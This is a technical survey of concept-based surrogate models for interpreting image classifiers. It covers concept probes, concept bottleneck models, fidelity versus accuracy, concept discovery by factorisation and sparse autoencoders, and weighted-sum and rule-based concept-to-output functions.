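# Concept-based surrogate models for debugging and intervening in neural networks

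## What a concept-based surrogate is

A concept-based surrogate is a simple model that approximates a trained neural network using properties that people can name. For example, a network that identifies birds takes the pixels of a photograph and outputs a species, and the calculation in between involves a very large number of unlabeled values. The surrogate instead predicts which features the bird has, then uses those features to predict the species. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, it might predict a red head and black wings, and from those two features the species. If its answers match the network's closely enough, people can study the short list of features and the rule that links them to the species, instead of the network.

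Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, used this woodpecker to introduce the method, which they named concept-based model extraction.

### Two functions in place of one

The target network is the trained network under study. It computes its output in successive layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are that layer's activations.

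A concept is a property of the input that people can name and judge, such as "red head" in a photograph or "fluid in the lungs" in a chest x-ray. A human decides what the concept means, and *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) also bases its definition on this. Papers from the 1990s instead use "concept" to mean the whole classification that a network has learned. A concept value records whether, or how strongly, the concept is present in one input. For example, the value of "red head" is yes or no, while the value of "shape" might be square, ellipse or heart. A surrogate's concept vocabulary is the set of concepts it may use.

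A surrogate, concept-based or not, is a simpler model that researchers fit to reproduce the outputs of another model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists decision trees, rule lists and sparse linear models as typical forms. A user can reason with any of these directly, without querying the original model.

Write f for the target network and x for an input, so that f(x) is the network's output. The surrogate has two parts. The input-to-concept function p takes x and returns a value for every concept in the vocabulary. The concept-to-output function q takes those values and returns a prediction of the network's output. The surrogate as a whole is q(p(x)), and the hope is that

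f(x) ≈ q(p(x)).

Kazhdan and colleagues call a network "concept-decomposable" if some p and q make this approximation a good one. Not every network has to be. For example, a network may identify birds partly by the habitat behind them. If the vocabulary covers only body parts, q has no direct access to the habitat. The quality of the fit is therefore evidence about the network, although a poor fit can also mean that p or q was too weak.

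Kazhdan and colleagues tied the surrogate to one particular network, and not merely to birds, in two ways. They built p from small models that predict each concept from the network's own activations, and they fitted q to the species the network had named, right or wrong. For q they tried decision trees and logistic regression, which scores each species by a weighted sum of the concept values.

Such a surrogate has four uses. An engineer can read q to check whether the network uses concepts as intended, for instance whether a red head counts towards the red-headed woodpecker. When the network errs, the concept values and the rule can help identify the concept behind the error. Someone who can't tell two species apart can learn how from q, if the network has learned the difference. Finally, a person who notices a wrong concept value can replace it and recompute the output, which the literature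 calls an intervention and this report calls a concept edit. A concept edit changes the surrogate's prediction but not the network, which takes further work to change.

### From rule extraction to concepts

The surrogate part of the idea dates from the 1990s, when researchers tried to turn trained networks into rules. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a network. It uses the network as an oracle, generating new inputs and recording the class the network assigns to each, so it doesn't run short of examples deep in the tree, where ordinary tree-growing methods have few left. It first expands the branch where the tree's disagreement with the network affects the most inputs. Thrun worked on if-then rules in the same period, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural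 Networks with Distributed Representations*, and there were already enough methods for a review, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*.

These trees and rules refer to the network's own inputs, which worked for the problems of the day. One TREPAN dataset described heart patients by 13 features, and another described members of Congress by 15, mostly their votes. People can read a tree over such features directly, but not one over the brightness of individual pixels.

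Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, showed how to locate a human concept inside a network that had not been trained to recognise it. To find "striped", for example, they compared the network's activations for pictures of striped things with those for random pictures. This gave them a concept vector, a direction in the space of activations that represents "striped". They then measured the share of zebra pictures for which shifting the activations slightly in that direction raised the network's score for "zebra". Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, credit this work with leading to concept explanations of trained networks.

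A concept vector gives a score for each concept and class, but not a model that predicts the network's output for a given photograph, and it doesn't show how the concepts combine. In 2020, Kazhdan and colleagues joined concept-based explanation with surrogate modeling. They built a surrogate in the tradition of TREPAN that takes concepts extracted from the network's activations as inputs.

### Heatmaps and concept bottleneck models

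The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it matters to the network's score. It shows where the important pixels are, but the viewer has to guess what about them matters. A bright patch on the woodpecker's head could reflect the colour of the feathers or the shape of the beak. Each heatmap also covers only one picture, so checking a claim about woodpeckers in general requires looking at many heatmaps.

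Kim and colleagues tested how well people read such maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to determine whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty crowdworkers looked at heatmaps from these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test was small and covered only two heatmap methods from 2017, but it shows that a heatmap can look convincing and still mislead people about a simple question.

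A concept bottleneck model is easier to confuse with a surrogate, because it has the same two-part form. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its current name and shape, though versions for recognising faces and animals date from 2009. They took an ordinary network, resized one layer so that it had exactly one unit per concept, and trained those units to match human concept labels. Everything after that layer sees only the concept values. They compared three ways to train the two halves:

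- independently, with q learning from the true concept values;
- in sequence, with q learning from the values that p predicts;
- jointly, by minimising the error on the final answer plus a weight λ times the error on the concepts.

The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On knee x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, the joint model's typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the joint model misnamed 19.9% of the test set and the ordinary network 17.5%. Editing the concepts also improved predictions on the x-rays, where filling in the true values of just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

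A bottleneck model replaces a network rather than explaining an existing one. The model q(p(x)) is itself the network, and it is trained to predict the correct answers. If a hospital already uses a network to grade x-rays, training a bottleneck model gives it a second network whose concepts can be inspected, but the first remains as opaque as before. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction, between models that use concepts to make predictions and methods that use concepts to analyse a model after training. The 2020 bottleneck model also needs concept labels for its training data, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that accuracy often suffers when the chosen concepts are not expressive enough.

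Some later designs fall between the two. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model puts a concept layer and a new classifier on the frozen activations of an existing network. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a synthesis of concept vectors and bottleneck models. Since the new classifier replaces the network's old one, the resulting model explains the old network only as far as the two agree. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls its model a concept bottleneck model, but it is a surrogate by the definitions above, because it is fitted to the scores that an existing network gives to the classes it most often confuses.

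### dSprites and CUB

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is one of two image collections that recur in this research. It contains small black-and-white pictures of a single shape, generated from six factors: colour (always white), shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (six values), rotation (40 values), and horizontal and vertical position (32 values each). Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 737,280 pictures. Kazhdan and colleagues kept 36,864 of them and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the combination of shape and size, 18 classes in all. Because the factors are independent, position and rotation don't help predict the shape, so a network that gets every answer right must have learned to recognise shape (and, in the harder task, size). Researchers therefore know in advance what a good surrogate should find, which they almost never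 know with real data.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) is the realistic counterpart. *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The attribute labels are noisy because one crowdworker, not a bird expert, labelled each photograph, and workers differed on details such as whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled as having black wings, all of them get that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, leaving the 112 concepts that most later work uses, including that of Kazhdan and colleagues.

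After the cleaning, all CUB photographs of a species carry identical concept labels, even where the bird's legs are out of the frame or a female looks unlike the male. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the cleaned labels agree with the original labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model can score perfectly on the cleaned concepts by recognising the species and outputting that species' labels, without detecting any individual feature. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the original labels, the best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Noise in those labels lowers that figure, so it is not a strict upper limit. Still, concept models commonly exceed 70% accuracy on CUB, and the labelled concepts alone are unlikely to account for that.

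### Fidelity and accuracy

Two percentages describe how good a surrogate is. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target network, whether or not that answer is correct.

A surrogate's fidelity can differ widely from its accuracy. Suppose a network is right on 80 of 100 images and the surrogate agrees with it on 75. The surrogate could be right on anywhere from 55 to 95 images. It gets 95 right if all 75 shared answers are correct and it is also right on the 20 images that the network gets wrong. It gets 55 right if it shares all 20 of the network's errors and disagrees only where the network is right.

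The table below lists measured results. The heart-disease and DNA rows come from Craven and Shavlik, and the dSprites and CUB rows come from Kazhdan and colleagues.

| Task | Network accuracy | Surrogate fidelity | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 94.1% | 81.8% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 85.7% | 87.6% |
| dSprites, shape and size | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| CUB | 82.7% | 74.4% | 70.8% |

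The network makes no errors on dSprites, so the tree's accuracy is the same as its rate of agreement with the network. On the DNA task, the tree is right more often than it agrees with the network, so it must get some cases right that the network gets wrong.

The gap can be wider when the output is a number. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate, without concepts, to its predictions. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's output, but it predicted the true costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on them. On the true costs, R² (where 1 is perfect) was 0.67 for the surrogate, 0.78 for the directly trained linear model, and 0.87 for the network.

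For debugging, the measure that matters is fidelity, or how often the surrogate's output matches the network's. If the network mistakes one woodpecker for another, a useful surrogate makes the same mistake, because a correct answer would hide the problem. But two models that are both often right will often agree, even if neither was fitted to the other. In the comparison by Kazhdan and colleagues, the bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues matched the CUB network on 77.5% of test photographs, slightly more than the surrogate did, although it was not fitted to that network's outputs. Fidelity is therefore only one test of faithfulness, which is how well the surrogate reflects what the network computes, and a surrogate can pass it without using concepts the way the network does.

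## Reading concept values from a network's activations

The input-to-concept function p consists of probes, small models that predict each concept from the target network's activations. The probes use these activations because a separate model trained to recognise red heads would give the same answers whichever bird classifier was being studied. If a probe correctly predicts "red head" on new photographs, the network has kept information about red heads, though it may not use it to classify the bird.

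### Fitting a probe

The engineer first chooses a layer. Early layers of an image network respond mostly to edges and textures, and later ones to parts and whole objects, so engineers usually look for a concept like a beak in a late layer. The engineer then runs photographs with and without the concept through the network, records the activations at that layer, and fits a classifier that separates the two groups. Finally, the engineer tests the classifier on photographs that were not used to fit it.

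Most probes are linear. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used logistic regression on convolutional networks, whose layers consist of filters. Each filter produces a small map of where its pattern occurs in the picture. Fong and Vedaldi averaged the map of each filter k into a single number a_k and predicted the probability that the concept is present as

σ(b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K).

Fitting determines the weights w and the offset b, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights form a concept vector of the kind Kim and colleagues introduced. Moving the activations in its direction raises the probe's value for the concept. Since most concepts are absent from most pictures, Fong and Vedaldi sampled pictures with and without the concept equally often during fitting. They also balanced the test set, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

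The test on new photographs is essential. When a layer has more activations than labelled photographs, some linear boundary can almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the photographs used for fitting is therefore only weak evidence that the layer encodes the concept.

Some single filters roughly correspond to concepts, but Fong and Vedaldi found that weighted combinations of filters represented concepts better on average, by up to a factor of four for some colours. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, accuracy stopped improving at around 50 filters for most kinds of concept and at around 15 for scenes. Many filters contributed to several concepts.

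### When a straight boundary fails

A linear probe works only if a flat boundary can separate the activations of inputs that have the concept from those of inputs that don't. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) explain in *Concept Activation Regions* why such a boundary may not exist even in a very accurate network. Suppose a network distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its final layer is linear, so training pushes the activations for the four animals into groups that flat boundaries can separate, but it doesn't push the two striped animals to the same side of a boundary. If tigers and zebras end up at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, no straight line separates the striped animals from the rest.

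Their alternative is a concept activation region, which can consist of several separate clusters. For a new activation h, it compares how close h lies to examples with the concept and to examples without it:

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, examples with the concept) − average of κ(h, examples without it).

Here κ is a kernel, a measure of similarity that shrinks as two activations move apart. A positive ρ means that examples with the concept are denser around h than examples without it. Computing ρ from every stored example is slow, so Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which has a similar curved boundary that depends on only some of the examples.

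They fitted both kinds of probe to networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and CUB birds, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, and tested them on 100 new examples. The regions were substantially more accurate than the linear probes, especially in the last layers, which have fewer activations and so make a flat boundary harder to find. In the two earliest layers tested in the bird network, accuracy for some concepts was no better than chance.

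Crabbé and van der Schaar also computed the share of each species' photographs that fell inside each concept's region. Across CUB species and concepts, these shares had a correlation of 0.86 with the shares based on human labels. Kim and colleagues' scores had a correlation of 0.52 and, for example, linked American crows to yellow wings. The comparison somewhat favours the regions, because Kim and colleagues' scores measure how the network's output responds to a concept, not how often the concept is present. The accuracy results are therefore better evidence for curved boundaries.

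Curved boundaries also have drawbacks. A region with a curved boundary has no single direction along which to shift the activations, so the sensitivity test of Kim and colleagues no longer applies directly. A flexible probe can also assemble a concept from simpler information that the network never combined, which makes the probe's success harder to interpret.

### What else a concept vector contains

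A probe is named after its labels, but fitting it will use any difference between the pictures with and without the concept. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested this with generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When only triangles could be red in the training data, the concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in partly similar directions. Kim and colleagues' score then suggested that the network used redness to recognise striped triangles, but it probably didn't, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles. Even when colour and shape were independent, the vector for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so it also meant "not blue" and "not green".

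The choice of negative examples also matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and fitted probes for clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, using 70 images per concept. The probes' accuracy was 50–65% with random images as negatives and 60–75% with images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. Probes for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which are unrelated to the disease, reached 80–90% accuracy. A surrogate built from these probes would detect the artefacts more reliably than the clinical concepts.

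High accuracy also doesn't show which layer to use. In the network for coloured shapes, probes for shape were over 93% accurate at every layer tested, yet moving the activations towards "cross" raised the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at the next. The layers split evenly on the direction of the effect for only 5.5% of concept-class pairs in this network and 2.1% in a network for ordinary photographs. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting vectors at several layers and checking whether they depend on position, since a vector fitted to pictures with stripes on the left can come to represent "stripes on the left". Averaging each filter's map, as in Net2Vec, removes most of this dependence, but also discards position information when it matters.

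### The CME procedure

Kazhdan and colleagues made the choice of layer part of the fitting. Their method, CME, needs the network, its training images, and concept labels for a small share of those images. It has four steps:

1. Run all the training images through the network and record the activations at every layer.
2. At each layer, fit a separate probe for each concept. With L layers and k concepts, this makes L × k probes.
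3. For each concept, keep the probe from the layer with the lowest error rate and discard the others.
4. For a new image, run the network once and give the activations at each chosen layer to the probe kept from it. The k answers are p(x).

The layer chosen for concept i is the layer l whose probe, gᵢˡ, has the lowest error. Different concepts can come from different layers, so no single layer has to suit both colours and whole body parts. A probe can also have more than two possible answers. For "shape", one probe predicts square, ellipse or heart, whereas Net2Vec needs a yes-or-no probe for each shape and takes the most likely.

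On dSprites, the probes used label spreading, a method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. It links images with similar activations and passes the known labels along the links, more strongly between images with more similar activations, until the labels stop changing. It works well if images with the same concept value have activations that cluster together. Plots of the activations showed such clusters for shape in the network's last layers. Kazhdan and colleagues found that 100 labelled images were enough.

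The probes read shape accurately from the network trained to name shapes, and both shape and size from the network trained on the combination. They did poorly on concepts that didn't matter for the task. Kazhdan and colleagues count the poor results as a success too, since the task didn't require that information. The poor results are weaker evidence, though, because the probes may have had too few examples. Horizontal position has 16 values in their version of dSprites, so 100 labelled pictures provide only about six examples of each.

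Kazhdan and colleagues compared CME with Net2Vec, using the convolutional layer that suited Net2Vec best. A surrogate built on Net2Vec's concept values matched the shape network on only 24.5% of pictures, against 100% for CME. This is partly because CME could also use the layers after the convolutional ones, where the shapes were well separated. But a surrogate that always answered "square" would match about a third of the time, so 24.5% also suggests a problem in how the comparison was set up.

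CUB was harder, and Kazhdan and colleagues used 15 labelled photographs per species, or 3,000 in all. They also replaced label spreading with logistic regression, which worked better, so the bird results did not depend on CME's ability to learn from unlabelled images. The full labelling effort covered more than these 3,000 photographs, because the cleaned labels came from majority votes over a larger set.

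They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. For "red head", precision is the share of photographs the probe marks "red head" that really show one, and recall is the share of red-headed birds it finds. Averaged over the 112 concepts, F1 was 86.3% for CME, 85.9% for Net2Vec and 92% for the concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues. The difference between CME and Net2Vec is well within the variation between runs, so choosing a layer for each concept brought no clear benefit here. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that the last convolutional layer of this much deeper network already contained the information the probes needed. The bottleneck model had the advantage of training on concept labels for the full training set. All three scores may partly reflect species recognition, since the cleaned labels are identical for every photograph of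 a species.

### Counting wrong concepts per image

Average accuracy over concepts doesn't show how the errors are distributed over images. Suppose a probe for shape and a probe for size are each right on 90% of images. Their average accuracy is 90% however their errors overlap, but a rule that needs both values will have a wrong input for 10% of images if the probes fail on the same ones, and for 20% if they never fail together.

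The chance that an image has at least one wrong concept value rises with the number of concepts. With 112 independent concepts, each read correctly 99% of the time, about 68% of images would have at least one wrong value (1 − 0.99¹¹² ≈ 0.68).

Kazhdan and colleagues therefore introduced the misprediction-overlap measure, or MPO. For any number m, it is the share of test images with at least m wrong concepts:

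MPO(m) = (images with at least m wrong concept values) / (all test images).

Perfect probes have an MPO of zero for every m ≥ 1. Summing MPO(m) over all m ≥ 1 gives the average number of wrong concepts per image, and the curve also shows how the errors cluster. For example, an average accuracy of 98% over 112 concepts means 2.24 errors per image. That could be about two errors in every image, or nine in a quarter of the images and none in the rest. In the second case, an engineer could rely on most of the concept values but would need a way to recognise the images with errors.

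CME got at least four concepts wrong on a quarter of the CUB test photographs (MPO(4) = 0.25). Net2Vec's values were within one percentage point of CME's throughout. The bottleneck model did better but still made errors on a substantial share of photographs. These figures treat all 112 concepts as equally relevant. The same measure can leave out concepts that don't affect the answer, which makes it more useful for debugging.

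### Where the concept labels come from

CME used the concept labels included in the CUB dataset. Most networks' training data has no concept labels, so the labels for a probe have to come from somewhere else.

The labels for training probes can come from a separate collection of pictures. Fong and Vedaldi used Broden, which has over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. An engineer can run these images through any image classifier and fit a probe for each concept without labelling anything. But the probes can only cover concepts labelled in the collection, and Broden's are no use for finding fluid in the lungs. A probe may also work differently on the kind of data the network normally handles than on the collection's pictures.

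People can also label examples specifically for this task. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, built a system that cuts images into patches and places similar ones close together. The user marks some patches as containing a concept, such as a shadow, and the system trains a small network on the target network's activations at one layer. The system then scores every patch from 0 to 1, the user corrects the scores, and the process repeats. Correcting patches that the system had misclassified with high confidence helped most. The user can define any concept that is visible in a patch and can start from places where the target network fails. However, every new concept takes human time, and the vocabulary will lack any concept that nobody thinks to look for.

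Vision-language models, which are trained on pictures together with text, can replace most of this labour. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to get labels from them. A model such as CLIP turns the picture and the phrase "red head" into two lists of numbers, and their similarity serves as the concept value. A detector such as Grounding DINO draws a box around the red head if it finds one. A model such as LLaVA can answer the question "Does this picture show a red head?" Each method takes unlabelled pictures and a list of phrases, and a language model can write the list.

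*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human ones on CUB, celebrity faces (CelebA) and computer-generated scenes of simple objects (Shapes3d). The table gives precision and then recall, averaged over concepts.

| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
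| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

No model was best everywhere, and the models labelled the simplest pictures worst. Debole and colleagues suspect this is because the generated scenes look too unlike the models' training data. Grounding DINO's result on CUB is surprisingly good, since even the crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs often differ from the cleaned ones. It would be unwise to expect a similar result on another dataset. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may do better but would cost more to run.

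Poor labels don't necessarily reduce the accuracy of the final answer, which makes them easy to miss. One bottleneck model in the same comparison, trained on CLIP's similarities, classified celebrities by gender with an F1 of 0.99. Yet its concept values ranked pictures with a concept above pictures without it only 41% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses expert labels for a small part of a dataset and spreads them to the other pictures through CLIP's representation of them. This resembles label spreading in CME, but uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each value is. With labels for as little as 1% of the data, the concept values were more accurate than those from vision-language models alone, and the uncertainty estimates helped to choose which concepts to label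 next. The values describe what is in the picture as CLIP represents it, not what the target network has kept, so an engineer building a surrogate would still have to use them as labels for probes on the target network.

### Discovering concepts without labels

The methods described so far search the activations for a concept that has already been named. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* calls this concept detection. Concept discovery searches the activations for recurring patterns, which people then have to name, so it can find concepts that nobody had thought to label.

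Most discovery methods solve versions of one problem, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, set out. Stack the activations for many images into a table A, with one row per image or image region. Then find a dictionary D, a list of directions, and a table of coefficients Z so that

A ≈ Z Dᵀ.

Each row of A becomes a weighted sum of directions, and the weights in Z are the concept values. The methods differ in how they constrain this sum. Clustering uses only one direction per row. Non-negative matrix factorisation can use several but no negative numbers, so directions add and never cancel. A sparse autoencoder computes Z with a small neural network and keeps only a few weights above zero.

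Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, applied matrix factorisation to the last feature maps of image classifiers. Their method, ICE, takes images of one class and treats each position in each map as a row of A. It outputs a set of directions and a score for each direction at each position, which can highlight the relevant part of a picture. ICE can also feed Z Dᵀ, which approximates the original activations, to the rest of the network and check how much the network's output changes. With 30 or more concepts per class, accuracy fell by 2–5 percentage points.

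Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the discovered concepts. The 157 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of example pictures showed the same concept. For one network trained on everyday photographs, they were right 74% of the time with non-negative factorisation, 66% with clustering, and 38% with principal component analysis, a standard factorisation that allows negative numbers. Guessing would give 20%, and the averages exclude anyone who scored below that. Principal component analysis had reproduced the network's outputs best, so its concepts were the most faithful but the hardest to recognise. Participants were no less confident about these concepts, at 78%. The advantage of non-negative factorisation over clustering was statistically significant for only one of the three networks tested.

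*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applies the same factorisation to crops of pictures. It uses the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because using only correctly classified ones would hide the concepts behind errors. For "chain saw", the directions seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. To read a new picture, CRAFT keeps the dictionary of directions fixed and finds the non-negative weights that best reproduce the picture's activations. If people can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged several things into one. Users still have to guess what each concept represents from example crops and choose how many concepts to extract.

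Sparse autoencoders scale better because they train in small batches, like any other network. Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders reproduced the activations of large vision networks more accurately than the older methods at the same sparsity. But changing only the random starting values produced different dictionaries. When they paired each direction with its closest match from another run, the average similarity was about 0.5 for one common design, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They interpreted this roughly as half the concepts surviving and half being new, although the same average could arise if every concept shifted. Requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations made the dictionaries much more stable.

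*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows theoretically why different runs are likely to give different dictionaries, and improves stability with small changes to the design and training. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single-pass calculation of Z with a separate optimisation for each input. Across four vision and language settings, this made the dictionaries 17.6% more consistent between runs, and the coefficients 35.9% more consistent, than the average of six sparse autoencoders.

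A stable direction still needs a name. Some methods use CLIP to find a matching word automatically, but the user can't choose in advance which concepts the directions will represent. An engineer interested in the concept "red head" may find no direction for it, even if a probe could have read it from the same layer.

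## Predicting the network's output from concepts

The second half of the surrogate is a function, q, that predicts the network's output from concept values. To train it, Kazhdan and colleagues ran the probes on all the training images and paired each image's concept values with the class the network had given it. They used the probes' values even where human labels existed, so q was trained on the same kind of imperfect values that it receives later.

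### Network outputs or true labels

The engineer has to choose what q should predict. If y is the correct answer for input x, the options are to minimise

average of loss(q(p(x)), f(x))   or   average of loss(q(p(x)), y),

where the loss measures how far a prediction is from its target.

Training q to predict the network's output makes q(p(x)) an approximation of the network. This requires no true labels, so the engineer can use any inputs the network can process. Training q to predict the true label instead produces a new classifier on the same activations. Suppose a network labels any bird on a tree trunk a woodpecker. To match the network's output, q has to reproduce these mistakes, so "tree trunk" will probably get a large weight if it is in the vocabulary. When q is trained on true labels, it may rely instead on the shape of the bill, which the activations can encode even if the network's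 last layer doesn't use it.

Most post-hoc concept bottleneck models are trained to predict the true labels rather than the original network's outputs. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) fitted a linear probe for each concept with 50 pairs of images, then trained a linear classifier to predict the correct label from the concept values. On one set of skin-lesion images, a classifier using eight clinical concepts ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one with probability 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. This shows that the concept classifier is accurate, but not that the original network used those eight concepts, or even that the two models make the same mistakes. For some of the other datasets, the "original model" was itself a linear classifier that the researchers had trained on CLIP's activations.

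The targets f(x) and y can be nearly identical on training images, because a large network often classifies almost all of these images correctly. An engineer who wants q to capture the network's errors should therefore include images that the network was not trained on. Fitting q to the network's scores for all classes also helps, since these scores vary even among correctly classified images.

### A weighted sum of concepts

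The simplest q is a weighted sum. Suppose that fitting to a network's scores gives

woodpecker score = −1 + 3(red head) + 2(chisel bill) − 1(webbed feet),

and that the probes give a photograph the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The network's own score for the photograph is 2.4.

| | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Red head | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Chisel bill | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
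| Webbed feet | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| **Surrogate's score** | | | **1.3** |
| Left unexplained | | | 1.1 |
| **Network's score** | | | **2.4** |

The surrogate attributes the woodpecker prediction mainly to the bird's bill. The remaining gap of 1.1 could have several causes. The probe's value for the head may be too low, since 0.57 instead of 0.2 would close the gap. The network may also be using something outside the concept vocabulary, such as the tree trunk, or combining the concepts in a way that a weighted sum can't express.

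A classifier for 200 species needs one such sum per species. With the 112 CUB concepts, that makes 22,400 weights, which is too many to read. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of the weights:

α × (sum of absolute weights) + (1 − α) × (sum of squared weights).

The first part pushes weights that contribute little to exactly zero, so that each class depends on fewer concepts.

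The contributions in the table add up to the surrogate's score, which is not true of every q. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare three definitions of a concept's contribution:

- insertion, the change in the score when the concept is added to an input with no concepts (for "red head", from −1 to −0.4);
- occlusion, the change when the concept is removed from the full set (from 1.3 to 0.7);
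- gradient times input, the slope of the score with respect to the concept, multiplied by its value (3 × 0.2).

All three definitions give 0.6 here. Kůr and colleagues prove that whenever q is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum), the definitions agree and the contributions plus the constant add up exactly to the surrogate's output.

The three definitions can disagree for other functions. Suppose the score is red head × chisel bill and both values are 1, so the score is 1. Insertion gives each concept 0, because neither changes the score alone. The other two definitions give each concept 1, for a total of 2. Contributions also generally stop adding up to the output when scores are converted to probabilities, so an engineer should report contributions to the score. Even when the sum is exact, it equals the surrogate's 1.3, not the network's 2.4.

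### Trees and logical rules

A weighted sum gives a red head the same three points whatever else is in the picture. A decision tree can instead check the head only if the feet aren't webbed. It can also directly use concepts with more than two values. The tree that Kazhdan and colleagues extracted from their shape network tests only the value of "shape", as it should. Trees become hard to read when many concepts each add a little evidence, because they need separate branches for many combinations of concepts, while a sum needs only one weight per concept.

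Logical rules state the combinations explicitly. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, obtain them from a small neural network for each class. Its first layer computes a relevance γ_j for concept j by adding up the absolute values of the weights attached to it. It then converts these into shares,

α_j = exp(γ_j/τ) / Σ_l exp(γ_l/τ),

where a lower τ gives more of the total to the most relevant concept. Training penalises the entropy of the shares, −Σ α_j log α_j, which is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal. This pushes the small network to use few concepts.

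To extract a rule, Barbiero and colleagues round the values of the remaining concepts to yes or no at 0.5. They then list the combinations that occur in the data, along with the small network's output for each. Each combination with the output "yes" becomes a formula such as "chisel bill AND NOT webbed feet". They join these formulas with OR to make a rule for the class, adding them in order of how many examples each covers, as long as this improves the rule's accuracy on separate validation data.

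Rounding discards information, so the rule only approximates the small network. The photograph in the example becomes "no red head, chisel bill, no webbed feet", and so would an otherwise identical one with a red-head value of 0.45. Barbiero and colleagues trained the small network on true labels, so the rules explain that network's decisions rather than another classifier's.

### Mixtures of simple experts

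Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, used the same kind of rules but fitted them to an existing network's outputs. They also assumed that one rule set can't cover every input, because birds of one species may be recognisable by different features in different photographs. Their procedure creates several "experts", each with its own rules:

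1. A selector reads an image's concept values and decides whether the first expert should handle it. Selector and expert learn together. The expert has to match the network on the images it accepts, and the selector has to accept at least a set share of them.
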